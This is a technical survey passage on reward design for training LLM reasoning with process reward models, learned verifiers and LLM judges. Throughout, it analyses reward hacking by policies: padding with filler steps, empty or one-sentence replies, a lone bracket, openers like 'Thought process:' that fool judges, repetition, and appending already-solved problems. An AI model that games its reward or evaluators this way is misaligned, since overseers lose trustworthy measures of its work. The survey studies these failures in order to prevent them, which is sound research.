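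In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how summed process rewards fail when combined with a correctness reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. Each run combined a reward for a correct final answer with one kind of learned reward. The table gives accuracy when the model always chooses its most likely next token and when it samples.

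| Training reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness and an outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Correctness and summed PRM scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correctness and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correctness and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

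Adding the outcome reward model did not improve training. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the model predicts whether an answer is right, which the training reward already captured exactly. Qwen2.5-Math's reward model also learned from answer correctness, so this result casts some doubt on how much that model contributed beyond the verifier.

With summed PRM scores as the reward, the policy's accuracy fell well below its starting level within one epoch. In one response, the policy had to find the tenth term of a number sequence but never did any arithmetic. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, then wrote steps of a single word or emoji. The return for the whole response was 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

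The PRM gave the emptiest steps low scores, 0.20 for the emoji and 0.13 for a step that read "nothing", but both scores still increased the sum.

The high scores for the opening steps probably come from the PRM's training labels. Gao and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of a larger model's eight completions from that point reached the right answer. Announcing a plan to find the pattern does not stop the larger model from solving the problem, so an empty step can easily get the label "correct".

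Penalising each step by a fixed amount or adjusting scores for length did not solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps or repeated sentences, some padded versions still scored higher than the originals under these fixes. For example, a filler step that earns 0.4 still adds 0.3 after a penalty of 0.1. Normalising the PRM's scores only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second epoch and 12.36% after the fifth, so a developer who stopped checking after two epochs would have missed the problem.

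### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. Write Pₖ for the PRM's score of step k. Clip uses a threshold η:

rₖ = min(Pₖ − η, 0)

No step can get a positive reward under Clip, so adding steps never raises the summed process reward. Clip instead favors shorter responses, because every step that scores below the threshold η lowers the total. With η at 0.9, a correct response with 30 steps scored 0.85 each loses 1.5. If correctness is worth 1, its total reward is −0.5, which is lower than the 0 that a wrong response with a single step scored 0.95 would get. Gao and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 5 in their main experiments, which makes it much less likely that a wrong response outscores a correct one.

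*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a similar penalty for agents. Part of its reward depends on a judge that looks for good working habits, such as repeatedly trying to fix a fault and testing again. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. Programs therefore check for repeated and empty commands and score each step −1 or 0, so an extra step never raises the total of these scores.

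Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring scores:

rₖ = Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁, for every step before the last two

rₖ = Pₖ, for the second-to-last step

rₖ = 0, for the last step

Adding up these rewards cancels every score except the first. The total is P₁ plus the correctness reward, which gives 1.95 for the correct response in the earlier example and 0.4 for the wrong one, no matter how many filler steps the wrong one has.

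Both changes prevented the collapse, which is their clearest benefit. The gains in accuracy over correctness alone are small. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, Delta solved five more of the 5,000 MATH test problems than correctness alone, and the combination solved 43 more. The combination also beat correctness alone on five other Qwen models, except on Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding.

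### When shaping preserves the best policy

Delta resembles potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, which here means the prompt and the steps written so far. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, these rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential is 0 at the end, the sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for every response to the prompt. Shaping then shifts the average reward of every policy by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for tasks of limited length, where the constant is the average potential of the starting states.

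The potential can be any function, however inaccurate. It can change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), as long as it is 0 in every terminal state.

Suppose the potential in the marble response is 0.50 for the prompt, 0.98 after the first step, 0.07 after the digits are struck out and 0 at the end. The three steps earn +0.48, −0.91 and −0.07, a total of −0.50. A response to the same prompt with 300 steps would also total −0.50. The invalid step therefore receives a large penalty, but the step rewards give the response as a whole no advantage or disadvantage over any other response to that prompt.

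A learned potential fails to preserve the best policy when the reward departs from this form. Delta departs from it because its total includes P₁, and the policy chooses the first step. For later steps, true shaping would subtract the score of the text before the step, which the policy can no longer change. Delta's return instead includes the score of the step itself. With a weight of 5 on correctness and 1 on the PRM, a step that scores 0.4 higher can offset an 8 percentage point drop in the chance of a right answer.

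*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that using a learned reasoning score as a potential preserves the best policy. But it sets the potential to 0 at the question, not at the end, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. That sum differs between responses, so the standard theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy is preserved.

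Faulty scores can also undermine the guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) takes potentials from a language model and states that the guarantee no longer strictly holds if more than about 1% of the model's outputs are malformed or out of range. It also states that the theorem doesn't cover systems in which a language model supplies general step rewards, so bad outputs in those systems can change which policy is best.

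Exact shaping has no effect in the outcome version of GRPO, because it adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and GRPO subtracts the group mean. Shaping can affect training only if the algorithm credits steps separately. *TACO* (2026), which rewards changes in correctness during tool use, applies shaping through GRPO's group normalisation and presents the theorem as an argument for its design, not as a guarantee.

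Even when the guarantee holds, it preserves the best policy under the verifier, including any way of exploiting the verifier, and prevents the PRM from adding a separate objective. If two responses both reach 1/4, one by valid steps and one by striking out digits, exact shaping gives them the same total reward. Shaping may help a policy find right answers sooner, but a developer who adds a PRM to make the reasoning valid wants the best policy to change.

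### Scoring a response by its worst step

PRMs work better for choosing among finished responses than for training. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs have a less clear advantage over outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, where using PRMs can lead to severe reward hacking. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to how the step scores are combined. For selection, developers typically rank responses by their lowest step score, while reinforcement learning adds the step scores up.

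Their method, PURE, uses the worst step in training as well. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return of step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ), if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0, if t > w

The worst step and everything that led to it receive its score, and later steps receive nothing. To get this result from ordinary training code, PURE transforms the scores before the code adds them up:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

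A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At PURE's setting of T = 0.1, the marble response's scores of 0.98, 0.07 and 0.60 become about 0.0001, 0.070 and 0.003, which add up to about 0.073, close to the lowest score of 0.07.

Cheng and colleagues show the difference on a nine-step response from training, in which three planning steps precede six steps of a flawed solution. Their PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps. Under the sum, the planning steps have returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training would therefore encourage the policy to plan but discourage it from attempting a solution. Under PURE, all nine values are negative, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty, −0.32.

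The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a verifier alone, a process reward model (PRM) alone, or the PRM on every problem plus the verifier on a random tenth of them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the PRM's scores over reasoning steps made training collapse at step 25, both with the PRM alone and with the verifier added. By step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

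The verifier covered only one problem in ten, so this run doesn't show whether full coverage would have prevented the collapse. The experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests it wouldn't have, since their policy collapsed even though every problem had a correctness reward.

With the minimum, the PRM-only run lasted until step 270. The PRM's reward then kept rising while the verifier's result, which the researchers recorded but did not use, fell sharply. They saw this kind of hacking in every PRM-only run. The run with answers for a tenth of the problems stayed stable.

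### Three ways to exploit a PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three reward hacks, each with a different cause. In one, the policy generates only planning steps and never solves the problem, because the summed process rewards favour planning and penalise attempts at a solution.

The policy can also learn to write its whole response as one step. This happened when the researchers subtracted a baseline at every step. Suppose two responses each have a total process reward of 0.5, and the baseline is 0.1 per step. A response with two steps keeps 0.3, while a response with eight steps ends at −0.3. Training then favours fewer steps until the PRM has only one long block of text to score. PURE avoids this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

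The last hack is an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if nothing follows it. Taking the minimum over steps also gives the policy no incentive to continue, since another step can lower the reward but can't raise it. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack unavoidable with current PRMs of this kind, and they counter it with the verifier, which gives an empty reply no reward.

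In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found much the same hack with another PRM. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME problems, using the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with one sentence, which said it would solve the problem step by step and so contained no error for the PRM to detect.

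Scoring a response by its last step did not work either. With a PRM from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The low accuracy means little by itself, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. Tiwari and colleagues therefore rephrased the trained policy's responses to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording.

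### How large PURE's gains are

The following averages cover five mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM, with verifier on 10% | Gain of the mixture over verifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 2.7 points |

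Cheng and colleagues emphasise a 5.0-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 points of which come from one benchmark, AMC23. The score there rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. Across the other four benchmarks the average gain was only 0.6 points, and on AIME the mixture solved one problem fewer than the verifier-only model. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours lucky scores on small tests.

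The smaller gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. Four benchmarks improved by between 4.0 and 5.2 points, and AIME stayed the same. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, two extra AIME problems account for about half of the gain. Together, the results from the three models suggest that the mixture helps, probably by less than 5 points, while using reference answers for only a tenth of the problems.

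### When both rewards accept the same failure

The verifier rejects empty replies, but a bad response can still earn a high reward if it ends in a right answer and the PRM scores it well. Cheng and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture with the process rewards doubled.

Through training step 360, the verifier rejected every highly repetitive response. At step 361, it accepted the answers in some of them for the first time, and some of those responses ran on until they hit the length limit. By step 365, reward and accuracy had both dropped sharply. Each step made one update to the policy, so the collapse took no more than five updates.

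The PRM could in principle have given the repetition a low score, but Cheng and colleagues say it didn't because its training data contained no such patterns. Each repeated step may also be true, and repeating a true step doesn't lower the minimum step score.

The researchers then gave no reward to accepted answers that their repetition measure flagged. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed. The timing supports their view that repetitive accepted answers caused the collapse. But this is one run with unusually strong process rewards, and the failed repair leaves open the possibility that repetition was an early symptom of a collapse already under way.

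### Scorers that learn during training

PURE's PRM stayed fixed while the policy changed. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), updates the scorer throughout training. Its scorer is a second language model, and the reward for each token is

rₜ = β log( π_φ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) )

Here π_φ(yₜ) and π_ref(yₜ) are the probabilities that the scorer and a fixed reference model assign to the next token, and β is a constant. Training adjusts the scorer so that the total reward over a response predicts whether the verifier accepts it. PRIME therefore needs no labels for individual steps, and the scorer keeps learning from the policy's latest responses.

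These updates address the drift that makes a fixed PRM unreliable. If a new kind of padding usually accompanies wrong answers, the scorer can learn to give it lower scores. But if the verifier accepts the padded answers, the scorer learns to give them higher scores, so PRIME would do little to prevent the repetition that appeared at step 361.

Models trained with PRIME are about as accurate as models trained with a verifier alone. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 48.9%, and their own verifier-only model averages 48.3%. The two models had different training recipes, so the gap is weak evidence about the scorer's effect.

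### Rewards for progress

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer. They measure that chance with a separate model, called the prover, which continues the solution from each point. A step that raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.2. A filler step that leaves it at 0.5 gets zero, so padding no longer increases the total reward.

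*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a similar ideal, in which the reward is positive for valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. It treats this ideal as a guide to design because nobody knows the true chance of success at every point.

A learned estimate of progress brings back some of the risk. Suppose an empty but confident step raises the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next step lowers it back to 0.5. The two changes cancel over the whole response. But if training credits each step only with its own change, the confident step still receives a reward of 0.4 and the next step receives -0.4.

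Like step labels based on completions, progress rewards give credit to an invalid step that leads to a right answer. Liu and colleagues describe a related method, StepWiser, which has the same weakness because it scores chunks of reasoning by the change in success rate.

### Scorers that write a critique first

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) defines a generative process reward model as one that writes a critique of a step before scoring it. Cheng and colleagues hoped that these models would detect empty replies and endless repetition.

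Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a generative process reward model (PRM) as a training reward. To label the PRM's training data, they had a language model check each solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer, and used the majority verdict on each step as its label. The PRMs were slightly worse when the labelling model saw the reference answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that the model then tended to accept flawed steps in solutions with right answers, as in the marble problem.

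The PRM examined every step but gave the policy a single reward of 0 or 1, based on its final verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on this reward averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained on reference answers. Training with a PRM that judged the steps without written explanations reached 44.1%, so most of the gain seems to depend on the explanations. The comparison doesn't test a hybrid of the PRM and an answer check, because the PRM's reward replaced the reference answers.

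This reward still needed a programmatic check, which gave zero to any response that did not have one answer in a set format with no text after it. Without the check, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded the appended problem and gave full reward, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues also tried using the individual step verdicts, but the policy exploited how the reward counted them. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the PRM accepted. A response with one bad step out of five has a share of 80%, but adding 15 trivial steps that the PRM accepts raises it to 95%. The policy raised its share by splitting simple operations into many small steps.

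Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. Ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, while a response written as one step could earn the full 1.0 at once. The policy put its whole solution into one step.

The most accurate variant used the step verdicts to decide which parts of a response to update. Training reinforced only the steps the PRM accepted in responses that scored above the group's average, and discouraged only the steps it rejected in responses that scored below. This variant averaged 44.0% across three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for updating every step according to the final verdict. It still needed a penalty on the number of steps, because the PRM struggled to find errors in very long solutions and the policy learned to write such solutions. If the PRM caught the error in the marble response, this rule would stop training from reinforcing the struck-out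 digits, but it would not discourage that step as long as the response scored above average.

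## Learned models that judge correctness when a program cannot

PRMs grade the reasoning, but a hybrid reward can also use a learned model to decide whether the final answer is right. The usual arrangement is a cascade. A program checks every answer, and a learned verifier then checks only the answers that the program rejects. If V is the program's result and M is the learned verifier's, each 1 or 0, the reward is

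R = V + (1 − V)M

In a cascade, answers that the program rejects go to the learned verifier, and an answer earns full reward if either check accepts it. If a string match rejects "25%" in the marble problem, the learned verifier can still accept it as equal to 1/4. But a single bracket also earns full reward if the learned verifier accepts it. The program cannot veto such an answer in a cascade, though it could under gating.

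Verifiers can reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors. One of these studies audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. It also introduced TinyV, a cascade with a 1.5-billion-parameter learned verifier. TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, but Gupta and Joshi note that the study doesn't report how often the learned verifier accepts wrong answers.

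### Error rates on hard-to-verify answers

Tao and colleagues measured both kinds of error before designing HERO. They took 250 problems, mostly chosen for difficulty or for answers in awkward formats, and had three language models answer each one, for a total of 750 responses. The reward model they tested scores a solution without using the reference answer, so they had to choose the score above which a solution counted as accepted.

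| Checker | Right answers accepted (recall) | Accepted answers that are right (precision) | Wrong answers accepted (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library, used directly | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify, as set up in the verl training software | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier, a learned verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
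| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

At its strictest threshold, the reward model is worse than the best rule-based checker on every measure. At its loosest, it accepts many more right answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones.

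These rates also show what a cascade would do. The overall accuracy that Tao and colleagues report implies that about 387 responses were right and 363 were wrong. The best rule-based checker accepts 265 of the right ones. Adding the reward model at threshold 1 would raise that to at least 355, but the checker would also send all 363 wrong answers to the reward model, which would accept 168 of them. The cascade's false-positive rate would therefore be 46.4%, the same as the reward model's alone. The program's perfect precision doesn't lower this rate because it applies only to the answers the program accepts.

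A cascade with general-verifier looks much better. It would accept about 23 wrong answers, and its recall would be 84% if the two checkers miss right answers independently. HERO instead avoids the problem by keeping every rejected answer's reward well below that of an accepted one.

Developers can fix some false negatives by improving a rule-based checker's configuration, which avoids giving the policy a learned model to fool. Two of the rule-based checkers in the table use the same library, yet their recall differs by 30 points. An audit that Gupta and Joshi review found that two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, so looser rules need testing too.

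### Why a static error rate understates the risk

The table's false-positive rates are averages over responses that ordinary models wrote while trying to solve the problems. Few such responses would be a lone bracket, so the rates are almost no evidence of how often a learned verifier accepts one.

Suppose a learned verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 30% of responses that are just a single bracket. If one response in 10,000 is a bracket, a test would still measure a false-positive rate of 2.0%. But on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, trying to solve it earns an average reward of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.12, while a bracket earns 0.30. The bracket earns more on any problem that the policy solves less than about 29% of the time.

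GRPO then strongly reinforces the bracket. If the learned verifier accepts one bracket in a group of eight and the other seven responses fail, the bracket's advantage is +2.65, the same as for a single correct answer. If only the program had scored that group, there would have been no update.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that a learned judge's error rate can differ between regular responses and those built to be bad. Its judge was 95.0% accurate on regular responses. Among the bad ones, it accepted 5.6% of those with a wrong but plausible answer, 11.5% of those with no final answer and 18.0% of those written to deceive it.

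Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. One study they review flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because it offered too little advantage over genuine attempts to answer.

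A learned verifier can also help without deciding the reward for any single answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues in which a small verifier checks about a tenth of the rejected answers to estimate how often the program rejects right ones. The method then corrects the training updates for that rate. If the verifier accepted a bracket as a correct answer, the error would distort the estimate instead of earning the bracket full reward. With real verifiers, the method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, but nobody has tested it against errors that a policy can exploit.

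### More accurate and easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested cascades in training. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained in most runs on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The learned verifier in the first cascade was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model not specifically trained to grade. Adding it to the program raised recall on DeepscaleR from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. The trained policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, 2.3 points more than with the program alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

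They then fine-tuned the same small model to grade answers, using about 20,000 examples that matched GPT-4o's verdicts. The tuned verifier was more accurate on the answers the program rejected, so they expected it to improve training.

To check for reward hacking, they sampled 1,000 training queries at each checkpoint, generated responses with the current policy and had GPT-4o score them against the reference answers. GPT-4o had earlier agreed closely with human graders on 1,000 examples. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the cascade with the tuned verifier rose sharply but the GPT-4o score did not, and near the end of training the GPT-4o score fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of meaningless text.

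| Learned verifier in the cascade | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Policy's benchmark average | Did the policy hack it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (program only) | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| Small model, untuned | 68% | 49% | 57.3% | No |
| Small model, tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0% | No |

(One sentence in the paper names the tuned model as a verifier that stayed stable, but it means the untuned model.) The benchmark averages come from each run's best checkpoint, so the 55.6% does not reflect the later collapse.

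The same split appeared on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the split came at step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the program alone and 60.6% for the cascade with general-verifier. On general science questions, it came after about 200 steps, and that policy finished at 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, down from 36.4% before training.

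Static accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which cascade would survive training, but it is less clear why the tuned verifier failed. When Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on deliberately bad answers, the tuned one accepted 29.5% of empty symbols and 10.6% of gibberish, while the untuned one accepted 23.6% and 20.8%. The policy exploited only the tuned verifier, even though the untuned one accepted gibberish about twice as often. They suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned model. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the same starting policy found the bracket exploit when it trained against the tuned model.

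Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference, because the prompts also differed. The prompt for untuned verifiers left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, while the prompt for tuned verifiers contained the question.

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict directly, over generative ones, which write out their reasoning first. They argue that a bad answer can steer the written reasoning toward acceptance. The discriminative xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in each main category they report. When they used it in a cascade, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o score throughout the run.

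### Judges that accept a colon

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it was given the reference answer.

The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of reasoning problems, using ten empty responses that included a blank space, a colon and several openings of this kind. The table compares the share of these responses each judge accepted with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary grading.

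| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary grading | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| general-verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B (the repaired judge described below) are almost equally accurate on ordinary grading, but they accept 66.8%, 14.6% and 0.1% of empty responses, respectively. A developer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

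Removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced the problem in mathematics, where the rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This is plausibly because a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference and credits the policy with the match. The difference between Huang and colleagues' prompts therefore looks important, although general-verifier and xVerify also saw the question and stayed stable in their runs. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question, removing it lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote over five verdicts was unreliable, and raised the average rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.6% to 40.4%.

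Zhao and colleagues also proposed a fix. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the problems, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect because the first sentence of a solution usually gives a plan without solving anything. None of these sentences overlapped with the ten test responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data to produce Master-RM-7B.

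Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. The untuned model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, an earlier model trained on those examples alone accepted 1.1%, and Master-RM-7B accepted 0.1%. Adding the truncated solutions helped most in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed responses, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and never trained a policy against it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later tested Master-RM on a large pool of new short strings that had fooled other judges. The repair mostly worked on these strings too. When a string replaced the whole response, at least one in the pool fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the dataset. No string fooled it when added to a full but wrong solution.

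Li, Wu and Liu tested a different repaired judge in training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on strings that fooled it and ran GRPO ten times with each version of the judge. False positives took over five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K with the original judge, but none with the repaired one. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Gupta and Joshi also report that a new search found strings that fooled the repaired judges in 9% to 31% of cases.

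In the same experiment, half of the MATH runs with the vulnerable judge finished without a collapse, so one clean run is weak evidence that a verifier is safe. Huang and colleagues had only one clean run each with the untuned verifier and xVerify. They had three with general-verifier, but Li, Wu and Liu saw reward hacking when they used it as the reward.

### Retraining the reward model alongside the policy

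A repair made before training covers only the exploits that its developer anticipated. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, instead update the reward model throughout training. Their reward model reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. That score is the policy's only reward. The program affects the policy only by helping to retrain the reward model, in these steps:

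1. The policy writes 16 responses to a problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The program checks the responses, and the method picks one that it accepts, at random, as the good example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the program still accepts the result, the assistant tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. If there is no valid pair, it skips the update.

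The design uses the program where it is most reliable. On VerifyBench's mathematics problems, 345 of the 360 responses that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it failed to accept 204 other correct responses.

The reward model began with an accuracy of 89.4%, higher than that of several larger verifiers. When Hong and colleagues kept it frozen, training collapsed at around step 120. The reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% and kept falling. With retraining, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy continued to rise. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks are:

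| Policy | Before training | Program only | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.6% | 57.5% | 29.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 38.5% | 42.2% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues give 38.9% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores they list average 29.2%.)

Cooper clearly prevents the collapse, but it beats the program alone by only about half a point on each model, and that difference could be variation between runs. On these problems, a developer could have reached nearly the same accuracy without a learned reward.

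The frozen reward model also weakens the case for discriminative verifiers. It outputs a score directly, without written reasoning that the policy could steer, and the policy still hacked it. The comparison with xVerify isn't exact, because xVerify judged only answers that a program had rejected, while the frozen reward model scored everything.

During Cooper's training, the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7%, almost the same as the frozen model's. Retraining therefore made the reward model harder to exploit but not noticeably more accurate on ordinary responses.

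The method doesn't guarantee this protection. The bad examples are solutions with altered answers, so the reward model is never trained to rank a lone bracket or a page of gibberish below a right answer. Retraining may lower the scores of such responses indirectly, or it may change the reward model too quickly for the policy to converge on one exploit. Hong and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

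The updates also depend on the policy still producing some right answers. If all 16 responses to a problem use an exploit, the program accepts none of them, so the reward model has no good example and learns nothing from that problem. Retraining therefore has to stop an exploit while it is still rare.

The program's errors also affect how Cooper trains its reward model. The marble response can become a good example despite its struck-out digits. Right answers that the program rejects for their form can never become good examples, so over time the reward model could learn to mark them down, even though recognizing such answers was a main reason for using a learned model.

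When the reward model gives a high score to a policy response that the program rejected, the response may be an exploit or a right answer that the program wrongly rejected. Training on all such responses as bad examples would teach the reward model to recognise new exploits as they appear, but it would also teach it to copy the program's mistakes. On VerifyBench, 28% of the responses that Math-Verify rejected were right. To separate the exploits from the right answers, a developer needs another source of judgement, such as human checks on a sample of the highest-scoring rejected responses.

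## Learned scores for style, rubrics and readable reasoning

Cooper could keep retraining its reward model because a program picked out correct answers to use as good examples. No program can do the same for concise proofs or sensible medical advice, because nobody has a fixed rule that defines either. If a policy learns to exploit a style score, the developer has no independent check that would label the exploit as bad. Style judges may also give poor answers credit for headings, disclaimers and a confident tone, because these features often accompany good answers.

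### A learned score for conciseness

Reasoning models often repeat steps or take irrelevant ones, which makes them expensive to run. Penalising the number of tokens can favour solutions that are short only because they leave out the argument. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to score conciseness instead.

The researchers started with DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. One language model wrote a more concise and a more redundant version of each solution. A second model scored the versions from 0.1 to 1, with lower scores for repetition, irrelevant steps and wasted words. The researchers kept only the concise versions with high scores and the redundant versions with low scores. They used these 65,878 examples to train and validate a scorer with 3 billion parameters.

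A language model produced the labels, so its prompt effectively defined conciseness. The prompt lists extra confirmation or verification as a sign of verbosity. A policy could therefore lose reward for checking its answer by substituting it back into the equation, although many developers would want that check.

The reward is a form of gating:

R = V · [1 + α · c · (s + d)]

V is the verifier's result, c is the conciseness score and α is a fixed weight. The term s = exp(−step/T), where T is the total number of training steps, falls from 1 to 0.37 during training. The term d is the exponential of the share of correct answers in the group, so it ranges from 1 to 2.72 and gives conciseness more weight on easier problems. In the earlier notation, λ = α(s + d).

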